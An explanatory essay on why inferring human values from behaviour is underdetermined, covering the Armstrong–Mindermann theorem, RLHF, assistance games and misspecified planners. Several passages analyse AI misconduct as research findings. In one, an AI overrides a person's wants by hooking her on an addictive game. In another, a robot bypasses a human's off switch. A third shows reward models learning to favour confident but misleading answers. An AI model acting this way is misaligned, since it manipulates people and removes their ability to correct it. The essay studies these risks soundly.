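Proposition 8, the result about negating both the planner and the reward function, doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo objected that one can add a double negation to any theory, so if this were a real problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so the example shows that value learning is different.

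If physicists swapped the words "positive" and "negative" for every electric charge, their theory would be just as short and make the same predictions, and nobody would be worse off. But a value-learning system takes the reward function out of its pair and maximises it, so if the sign is wrong, the system will pursue the opposite of what people want.

The negated version needn't look contrived either. One navigation program might store −25 for the ring road and −23 for the river road and choose the higher number, while another stores 25 and 23 as costs and chooses the lower. The programs are about equally long and always pick the same road. But a system that treated the second program's costs as rewards would send Ana round the ring road, and would rate a route with a traffic jam even higher. So even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true, and the shortest program kept Ana's values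 separate from her planning, its length would not reliably indicate whether she wants the numbers to be high or low.

Yet *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* concedes that the result looks highly theoretical, since it is usually obvious what other people want. Kokotajlo gives an example in which simplicity seems to help. Someone donates little to the poor, does so conspicuously and picks ineffective charities. One explanation is that they care about the poor but have a string of special excuses for how they give. A simpler explanation, which many of us find more convincing, is that they want other people to think they care.

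But a person would already take both of these explanations seriously. Nobody considers that the donor might want nothing, or might hate being admired and be very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can agree about each other's motives only because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* applies this to our whole understanding of other minds, which an observer couldn't deduce just by watching humans. A commenter suggested also using what people say, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now", but speech is part of a person's policy, so every decomposition compatible with that policy already predicts it. Armstrong added that the observer would still need a way to know whether the speaker was telling the truth.

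Some critics think the theorem is correct but unimportant. In the discussion under *How are you dealing with ontology identification*, a post about translating between an AI's concepts and a person's, one commenter calls the theorem "kind of silly" and mentions a long-postponed paper on how to get around it, which might get written at some point. The commenter doesn't give the paper's argument, but says that the possible planners and reward functions are "way too unconstrained" and that cognitive science could help by showing what human planners are like. This plan is sensible, but it relies on a further assumption about people, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

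Even allowing for the objections, simplicity can't reliably distinguish the right values from their opposite, though nobody has shown that a system that favours simplicity will prefer the wrong ones. The system therefore needs at least one assumption from elsewhere, which could be as modest as the belief that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This might be almost enough if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true, but the system will need many more assumptions if Conjecture 9 is true.

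## Why is this a core problem for alignment?

The theorem is an obstacle for alignment because an AI system that is supposed to do better than its users has to identify which of their actions are mistakes. Many other useful systems never have to do this. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2015, two years before Armstrong and Mindermann first circulated their proof.

### A model of mistakes is a claim about values

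In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem was to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version because a real system would have neither the table nor the computing power. He still considered it wide open, and thought it would be very tough even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

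The usual way to improve a machine-learning system is to make its model more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of Ana, the driver who overestimates the travel time on the river road, would reproduce her mistake. To choose better than she does, a system has to discard some of her behaviour, and its model of her mistakes determines which parts. The system treats the rest as what she wants. So a model of error is also a claim about values, and Christiano calls it "the main affair" in this kind of inference.

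Christiano doubted that anyone could write such a model down. He thought that describing how people depart from the pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing everything they do. There is also no obvious standard of perfect human behaviour to measure mistakes against. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf. Christiano could imagine cognitive science producing a better answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

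### The student who misses a deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. Most of us would assume the student wanted to finish on time and put the delay down to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

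An observer who assumes noisy rationality has no more reason to think the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier than to think the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A more sophisticated observer might know that people often give too much weight to immediate rewards, apply that bias here, and conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that a system that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could have the joy of writing it again.

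Whether even modest help is useful depends on why the student leaves work to the end. Brunnermeier (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, describes an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which people had three weeks to do three proofreading exercises and were paid for both quality and punctuality. A randomly chosen half were given weekly deadlines, and they spread their work more evenly. An assistant could also impose weekly deadlines on the student, which would help if the student misjudges the work but would be a nuisance if the student likes a rush at the end.

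### Why better prediction doesn't help

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well, so he asked what would be left to solve. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes a perfect predictor, which has all the evidence that behaviour can give. Its predictions would show us how late the student's paper will be and how the student would have coped with weekly deadlines, but not whether the student misjudged the work or likes finishing in a rush.

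Trying to make an imperfect predictor more accurate can favour the wrong values. In a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if a flaw in how it represents the plan makes it wrong on two days, it scores worse than the model with the wrong values.

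Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should also predict finer details, such as how the person does the task. They find it reasonable but not decisive, because a similar expectation had failed in language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but the models that best predicted the next word treated text as little more than a chain of words.

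More data also doesn't help when the errors are all in the same direction. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a woman called Alice puts off a tedious task that she cares about until the last of nine days. After six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Yet Biechy and colleagues observe in their survey of related work that researchers often treat the systematic biases of people who rate AI outputs as flaws in the data that better auditing and collection can fix.

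### An incentive to change the person

An AI that is uncertain about someone's values may have a reason to alter them. A mild version could already occur in advertising, where a system might show people manipulative ads and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model the extreme version, in which an AI can override a person's policy completely.

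The AI chooses once, at the start, whether to leave the person alone or to pick a new reward function R′ and turn them into someone who pursues R′ perfectly. After an override, the person's behaviour fits two accounts of their values. The first is that they still want what they wanted before, R, and are acting under compulsion. The second is that their wants have changed along with their behaviour, so they are now getting exactly what they want. Observation can't settle which is true, and the AI gives the second account a small probability ε.

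If the person is fully rational, leaving them alone is worth V\*(R), the most that anyone could achieve by their original wants. Overriding them is worth

ε · V\*(R′) + (1 − ε) · V^π′(R)

where π′ is the new behaviour. The first part is the value of satisfying the new wants, in case they count. The second is the value of the new behaviour by the old wants. Since the AI chooses R′, it can look for wants that are very easy to satisfy and barely interfere with the old ones.

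Suppose each of Ana's next hundred days can be worth at most one point to her. Her wants are hard to satisfy, so even perfect choices would earn only 60 points. The AI could use an addictive game to make her want to tend a virtual pet for a few minutes a day and otherwise live in the way that best satisfies her old wants. She would then score 100 points by her new wants and, because the pet is a slight waste of time, 59.8 by her old ones. If ε is 1%, the override is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2 points. This is more than 60, so the AI gets her hooked on the game, although it is 99% sure that she doesn't really want the pet.

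The AI has a much stronger reason to interfere when the person is biased. If Ana's mistakes would lose her ten points, leaving her alone is worth only 50, and the advantage of the override grows from 0.2 points to 10.2. Even with ε at zero, the AI would gain ten points by turning her into someone who pursues her old wants perfectly. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot shouldn't always obey an irrational person if it is to serve that person well. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would take control away from the person.

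With ε at 1%, the AI would sacrifice at most about 0.4 points of a rational Ana's original values, though at 20% it would sacrifice up to ten. An AI that could implant any wants wouldn't need to sacrifice anything, because it could make her want exactly the choices that were best by her old standards, and score 100 on one account and 60 on the other. Real methods of manipulation are cruder, and would probably sacrifice more of her original values. The model's main lesson is that an AI can take over someone's life without doing much harm by its own accounting. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

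A designer could set ε to zero by telling the AI to count only the wants that people had before it acted. This is also a normative assumption, and a questionable one, because people welcome some changes in what they want. The rule would stop the AI from giving a rational Ana a virtual pet, but not from correcting a biased Ana by force.

### Is an approximate answer good enough?

An AI might not need exactly the right values. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah allows that a system with a faulty model of human mistakes could still infer values close enough to the right ones to give us a great future. The outcome might be only slightly worse than the ideal.

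In one of Cross and colleagues' models, an AI's values must agree with human values on all but a small fraction of the possible states of the world, and the AI then optimises without limit. For example, suppose two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. An AI that shares these values, except that it values the crash at 1, will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, any error large enough to affect even one state allows a catastrophe like this.

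Their theorem shows that such an AI could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a milder but more natural error. People often choose things for what they lead to, and in the paper's main example, a learner that slightly confuses these means with ends becomes severely misaligned. Whether an approximate answer is good enough depends on where the errors fall and how hard the system optimises. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as choosing at random from the best few per cent of actions.

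Narrow value learning avoids much of the difficulty. Christiano agreed that a simple model of error is good enough where people behave more or less rationally, such as when driving somewhere, and said in 2015 that this had been sufficient so far. A system also doesn't always need a model of mistakes to outperform people. Imitation limits it to the level of the person it copies, but *What is narrow value learning?* points out that a supervisor can often judge behaviour that she couldn't produce herself. Someone who can't sing can still tell which of two singers is in tune. This approach assumes that people judge well rather than that they act well, which is often a safer assumption.

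### Don't people manage this every day?

Commenters on Armstrong's post about the agent with three buttons objected more simply that people usually predict each other's values, and that relationships and markets depend on it. Another reader replied that this works "only across small inferential gaps", because we mostly deal with people like ourselves. Both points have some merit. Our shared assumptions about each other are clearly good enough for ordinary cooperation, but that requires little knowledge of other people's values. A baker can sell a customer bread without knowing what else the customer values.

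One commenter argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough for an AI too. That morning the commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, which seemed enough to rule out the theories that people want nothing or want the opposite of what they do. The commenter thought a handful of such tests would remove most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied, as he did to Kokotajlo, that too many harmful ones would remain. The knife is a good test only because we already know that people would rather make a sandwich than stab themselves.

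Armstrong also predicted that the assumptions would look harder once somebody wrote them out. The commenter then proposed a scoring rule, one part of which favours reward functions that assign high reward to whatever the person did. That part counts Ana's evenings on the ring road as evidence that she prefers it, so it again treats her mistake as a value.

Even the modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want could mislead an AI. Another commenter asked what would happen if, for reasons nobody yet understands, human actions were making a dystopia more likely than random actions would. An AI that made this assumption would have to infer that we want the dystopia.

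Still, the ambiguity does little harm to a system that copies a skilled driver, or one that corrects Ana's travel times and lets her choose the road. It matters far more for the tasks Christiano thought a simple model of error probably couldn't handle, such as designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. People make systematic mistakes in these tasks, may not recognise a better decision when they see one, and disagree about what the decision should achieve. *Why we need a theory of human values* adds that practical methods of assessing values give different results in extreme situations, and that choosing between them requires a theory of what human values are. The objection is strongest against an AI that acts on its own estimate of what people want, optimises hard and overrules them when they disagree. Some researchers would rather build systems that never need such an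 estimate.

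## Which alignment methods assume the problem away?

Researchers who want an AI to act on people's values can deal with the planner, meaning the account of how people act on their values, in three ways. They can write it down in advance. They can try to infer it from data or justify it on other grounds. Or they can try to build a useful system without one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes the third approach. It describes a coding assistant that fills in only the text that is easy to predict, so that people can concentrate on the important design decisions. The assistant doesn't infer what they are trying to build.

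Most current methods fix the planner in advance. This assumption is easy to miss because it usually takes up a single line of mathematics and looks like a technical convenience.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Suppose an observer has recorded how long Ana's drives home take on average and how often she passes the river. Many patterns of driving would produce these averages. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, selects the pattern that is as random as possible while still matching them. This sounds like a way of assuming nothing beyond the data. But in the simplest case, the most random pattern is the one in which

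P(route) ∝ exp(R(route))

Here R(route) is the total reward of a route, and the observer adjusts the rewards until the averages match. This is the same noisy rationality, applied to whole routes instead of single choices. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls a person who behaves this way "noisily expert".

Ana overestimates the travel time on the river road. If she so often takes the ring road instead that it accounts for 98% of her evenings, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9 points, in favour of the ring road. The size of the gap depends on how much noise the observer assumes, but no amount of noise makes it favour the river road.

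### RLHF and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways developers turn a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the answers in a way that explains their choices. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

The raters only say which answer they prefer, so the developers need a rule for converting comparisons into scores. They use the Bradley–Terry formula:

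P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Training the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have extended noisy rationality from actions to direct comparisons like these. The formula is noisy rationality with two options, so it fixes the planner in advance. It assumes that raters may make mistakes but favour the better answer with a probability that depends only on how much better it is.

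Real raters also make systematic errors. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement will help them sleep. One answer says that the evidence is mixed, and another confidently promises results. The careful answer is one point better by the raters' own values, so noisily rational raters would choose it 73% of the time. But if a confident tone makes any answer seem 1.5 points better than it is, the careful answer seems half a point worse, and the raters choose it only 38% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices estimates the gap as ln(0.38/0.62), or about −0.5, and so learns to score confident promises above careful answers.

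Hiring a thousand more raters with the same bias would only make this estimate more precise. Some researchers let β, the reliability of choices, vary between raters or questions. This allows for carelessness, but the less popular answer still ranks lower for any positive β.

Training the assistant can then magnify the error. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that RLHF can do this when the learned reward departs from true quality. The paper models RLHF as "exponential tilting", which multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its learned reward. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer about the supplement, and the developers multiply the rewards by four before tilting, the confident answer's half-point advantage becomes a factor of e². The assistant then gives that answer 88% of the time, although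 only 62% of raters preferred it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on raters' comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. It compares the assistant's current probability of giving an answer with its probability before DPO training, treats a multiple of the logarithm of their ratio as the answer's reward, and uses that reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The raters' bias therefore directly affects the assistant's behaviour, without first appearing as a score that somebody could inspect.

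Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to model people as reasoning sensibly with limited time and attention, because psychologists have found that people are swayed by how a question is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought ordinary IRL had two flaws. A robot that watches someone make coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be to get coffee for the person. And someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they don't stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

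"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game of the same name (CIRL), now also called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which is the human's. The human knows the reward function. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible reward function and learns more by watching what the human does.

In one of their examples, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this would assume she clearly preferred staples and make 90 of them, which she would value at 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which she values at 50. She gives up 0.02 now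 and gains about four later. In the best joint strategy, therefore, she teaches the robot, and the robot treats her actions as lessons.

The robot learns by updating its belief after each action a:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(a | θ)

The last term, the probability that someone with values θ would take that action, is the planner. The robot is unsure about θ, but its designers have specified how a person with each possible θ behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the designers assume the person acts optimally as if the robot weren't there, the robot's best response is ordinary IRL. If the designers instead solve the whole game, they assume the person teaches as well as anyone could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this treats both players as programmable, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

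The game also assumes that she already knows θ and that θ never changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have such complete preferences in advance. They think people construct many of their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose.

### Why uncertainty about the reward doesn't cure a wrong planner

Assistance games are attractive for safety because a robot that isn't sure what people want has reasons to ask questions and accept correction. But the planner determines how quickly the robot becomes sure, and which values it settles on.

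Suppose an assistant thinks the view from the river road is equally likely to be worth eight points to Ana or twelve. It knows the true travel times and assumes noisy rationality with β = 2. If the view is worth eight, it expects her to take the ring road on 98% of evenings, and if the view is worth twelve, on only 2%. Each evening on the ring road multiplies the odds in favour of eight by about 55. After three in a row, the assistant wrongly puts those odds at more than 160,000 to one. Asking Ana which road she wants tonight won't help, because she will give the wrong answer for the same reason.

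The assistant could also be unsure about the planner and consider that Ana might have the travel time wrong. But her driving fits that explanation just as well as it fits the view being worth eight points to her, so watching her drive would not change the odds the designers set between the two.

A wrong planner can also remove the robot's reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human switch it off. Suppose the robot believes its plan is equally likely to be worth 3 points or −1 to the human. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. Deferring to her is worth 1.5 if she always makes the right decision, because she would block a bad plan. If she makes the right decision with probability p, deferring is worth 2p − 0.5, which is less than 1 whenever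 p is below 75%. A robot that wrongly believes she is right 70% of the time will bypass her, even if she is right 95% of the time.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has an incentive to defer both because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and because it assumes that the person is effective at acting on them. They agree that deferring is sometimes a mistake, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also show that a robot that is certain of someone's preferences has no reason to defer unless that person is perfectly rational. After three evenings on the ring road, Ana's assistant is nearly certain of her preferences.

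Help based on a wrong planner can leave people worse off than no help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward, with a robot helping them choose. When the robot didn't account for their learning, they did worse in almost every case than they would have alone.

### How far assistance games have scaled

For years, most assistance games were tiny, because planning under uncertainty about someone's goal takes enormous computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and allowed for a human who isn't perfectly rational. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier games still had fewer than twenty possible goals, while its own has more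 than 10⁴⁰⁰.

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to the blocks earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action, and it uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as a chess program does.

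Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training the assistant. Two chose actions by maximising reward, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Both were poor at predicting what real players did and much too good at building, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The assistants trained with these two performed worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on recordings of five people over 18 sessions.

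An assistant trained with one of these better models built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. Another, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built about 3% and saved the human almost no actions. In a study with 16 real people, participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than when they built alone. If a player removed one wrong block, this assistant often removed others like it.

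This is good evidence that the method can work with a realistic planner. But Laidlaw and colleagues could learn that planner only because they gave the players a blueprint to build from, so they knew each player's goal and could see which blocks were mistakes. Nobody has a comparable description of what Ana wants from her life, so her mistakes can't be identified this way.

Later work has made assistance games more practical without removing this difficulty. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape and assumes that she acts as if alone, nothing she does on her next move can stop it from building that shape, because even the move that best fits her real goal also fits the other one. If the robot assumes that she chooses her moves to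 inform it, one move is enough to correct it. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this assumption gives people more control even if it isn't accurate. But both versions assume noisy rationality, and the analysis leaves out other mistakes, such as putting a block in the wrong place, as too unlikely to matter.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a human and an assistant who play repeatedly can approach at least 63% of the best possible joint reward and that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee more. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. Seeing the reward would already solve much of the problem of learning someone's values.

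*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve its work enough to justify asking. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The researchers write that they "fix a user policy", which in practice means asking a language model to play a person with a given intention. The assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user in the test, which makes the test harder. But both are language models playing a user who already knows what they want, so the results don't show how the assistant would cope with someone who is mistaken about what they want.

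### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed how the wider field treats values. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a passing way. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% explicitly or implicitly relied on maximising a utility function. Only 9% based values on principles instead of preferences. An earlier review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also criticises missing definitions because they leave readers unsure which problem a paper addresses.

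The percentages probably overstate how common this is in alignment research as a whole. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues also had to use judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. They didn't record whether papers modelled people's mistakes, so their review doesn't directly show how many fix the planner. Still, a system that treats preferences as values and then maximises them has no obvious way to account for a preference that is itself a mistake.

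### When an assumption becomes an evasion

Researchers often state these assumptions openly. Ouyang and colleagues, who applied RLHF to GPT-3, write that the method aligns the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not with human values more broadly. Burns and colleagues say they assume nobody needs to settle hard philosophical questions about values before aligning an AI that does research well enough to avoid catastrophe. Smart and colleagues quote both remarks and see them as a sign that the field keeps postponing the question. But stating clearly what a method leaves out is useful because it helps other people see where to look for errors.

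The assumption may also be good enough for short tasks. Most raters can tell whether a summary is accurate or a recipe leaves out the eggs, and a user who gets a bad answer can usually ask again. Even a crude planner lets engineers build a system and find out where it fails. Laidlaw and colleagues learned that noisy rationality was a poor model of Minecraft players by building assistants with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that tiny errors in the assumed planner can cause large errors in the inferred values, but in its experiments more accurate planners consistently gave better results.

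The assumption becomes an evasion when an important conclusion depends on it and nothing the researchers measured could show that it is false. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in Minecraft by testing their assistant with real people whose goals they knew. It would be harder to avoid with superintelligent AI, which they mention at the end of their paper, citing Stuart Russell's argument that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling it. Such an AI would be helping with decisions that people get wrong in ways nobody has recorded, and its uncertainty about the reward would be little indication of whether its planner was right.

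RLHF runs into this problem much sooner. Developers commonly check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on, but those comparisons come from the same kind of raters. A reward model that had learned to reward confident promises about supplements would do better on this test than one that had learned what the raters actually value.

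## How wrong do inferred values go when the model of human error is wrong?

Any planner that researchers write down will be wrong somewhere. If small errors in the planner caused only small errors in the inferred values, a decent approximation of human psychology would be enough. Skalse and Abate (2023) call a mismatch between the assumed planner and the way people really decide *misspecification*. Their paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examines how much of it a system can tolerate.

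In a longer synthesis from 2024, Skalse and Abate give exact answers for the planners that most IRL methods assume: perfect optimality, noisy rationality and maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy planner's bonus for random choices favours plans that still work after a few slips. For example, someone might take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection would make the faster route slower.

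### What behaviour leaves open when the planner is right

Suppose first that the system has the right planner and unlimited data. If the person is noisily rational with a known β, or maximises reward plus entropy with a known weight on entropy, their behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change.

One is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

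R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the bonus from Magnac and Thesmar's proof, which a person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving, adjusted for the discount factor γ. Suppose Ana can drive straight home from work or stop at a bakery on the way, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per leg of the journey. If an observer sets Φ in the formula to 100 at the bakery and zero at work and at home, the leg from work to the bakery gains 90 points and the leg from the bakery to home loses 100. The second leg comes one step later, so its 100 points count as 90. The changes therefore cancel, and Ana would behave identically under both reward functions.

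The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. If a shortcut is equally likely to be clear or blocked, adding a point to the clear outcome and subtracting one from the blocked outcome doesn't affect the decision to try it. Skalse and Abate prove that neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the system learned, so they consider the ambiguity harmless there.

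A person who always acts optimally reveals less about their values. If Ana always takes her favourite road, the system learns which road is best but not how the others compare. Skalse and Abate show that a complete list of her optimal actions determines which policies are optimal. It generally doesn't determine how the other policies rank, except in an environment with one state and two actions. A system that can't carry out the best policy may therefore choose badly among the alternatives.

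### Measuring the distance between reward functions

We can't measure how wrong an inferred reward function is by subtracting it from the true one. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any preferences. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same road are almost equal, but they can lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate criticise *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which also studied errors in the planner, for measuring the distance between reward functions by subtraction.

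Skalse and Abate instead use *STARC metrics*, short for "standardised reward comparison". These remove any differences between reward functions that potential shaping or the reshuffling of outcomes could produce, divide each function by its size so that the units don't matter, and then measure the distance between the results. In the version they mostly use, the distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

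For example, suppose Ana can also take a motorway, which takes 27 minutes and has no view. Her rewards for the river road, the ring road and the motorway are −23, −25 and −27. A system that mistakes her error about travel times for a weaker liking for the view infers −27, −25 and −27. For a single repeated choice like this, the first step subtracts the average, which gives (2, 0, −2) and (−0.67, 1.33, −0.67). Dividing each by its size gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41). Half the ordinary distance between these is 0.71, the same as for any two uncorrelated reward functions.

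The measure is useful because it limits regret. Let R be the true reward function and R̂ the inferred one, and suppose the system switches from a policy π to a policy π′ that R̂ rates at least as highly. Then

V^π(R) − V^π′(R) ≤ U · (max V(R) − min V(R)) · d(R, R̂)

Here d is the STARC distance, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward functions. Skalse and Abate also prove a bound in the other direction, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with theirs up to constant factors. In Ana's case, the system sends her round the ring road, which loses two of the four points between her best road and her worst.

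### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate call a planner robust to an error if a system that makes the error still always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on what the system is for.

A system that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong only about β if it has to rank all policies correctly. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, even if Ana's β depends on what she wants. Likewise, a system that assumes maximum entropy can be wrong only about the weight on randomness. If people choose better options more often but follow some other formula, the system may misjudge how large one gap in value between options is compared with another, and so rank gambles wrongly.

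A system that needs only the optimal policies can work with a much less accurate model of human error. If it assumes noisy rationality, it finds those policies exactly when the person takes each available action some of the time and takes the best one, counting long-run consequences, more often than any other. Someone who takes the best of three roads on 40% of evenings, the worst on 35% and the middle one on 25% meets this condition. The system will rank the other two roads wrongly but will still recommend the best one. The errors that a helpful system most needs to correct break this condition. Ana usually takes the wrong road, and the student who misses deadlines usually starts too late.

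A system that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error by this definition, because it uses only the list of best actions, and any misreading changes its answer. Noisy choices contain other details, such as exact frequencies, that a system can misread and still identify the best option.

### Small errors that do harm

A system might do well enough without exact equivalence if its inferred values are nearly right, so Skalse and Abate also asked whether a small error in the planner guarantees a small STARC distance. They found no such guarantee for several common errors.

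If the assumed planner's output varies continuously with the reward function, as it does for noisy rationality and maximum entropy, then even a very close match between a person's choice frequencies and the planner's predictions doesn't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below any value less than the maximum of 1. For example, with β = 1, someone who prefers the river road by 0.01 points takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and someone who prefers the alternative by the same amount takes it on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two.

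Skalse and Abate accept that this proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. Requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't exclude these people, because potential shaping can make the rewards arbitrarily large without making anyone care more about the choice. Still, the result is less alarming than it sounds, because the STARC distance is relative to what is at stake. Confusing two nearly equal roads counts as a complete reversal even though the mistake loses only 0.01 points. The worry is more serious when people choose almost evenly between options because they are unreliable rather than indifferent. Someone choosing a pension may be nearly guessing about a decision that matters a great deal to them, and a small error in the predicted frequencies could then reverse an important value.

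A slightly wrong discount factor can also do harm. In the bakery example, both reward functions fit Ana's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.901, the second function undervalues the stop by 0.1 points, since 90 − 90.1 = −0.1. But the bonus can be any size, and if Φ at the bakery is 10,000 instead of 100, the error is ten points. Skalse and Abate prove that if the system and the person use different discount factors, however close, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds in any environment where the choice of action ever affects what happens next.

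They prove the same for errors about how the world responds to a person's actions, or about how the person believes it responds. In their example, an agent walks around a grid with a slippery floor. When it steps right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1 point for a step to the right. If both functions also treat steps to the left in the opposite way, watching the agent will never distinguish them. But on a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it intends, the first function rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

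The theorem applies even if the dynamics differ slightly in a single state. Ana makes this kind of error, since she is wrong about where she will be after 35 minutes on the river road.

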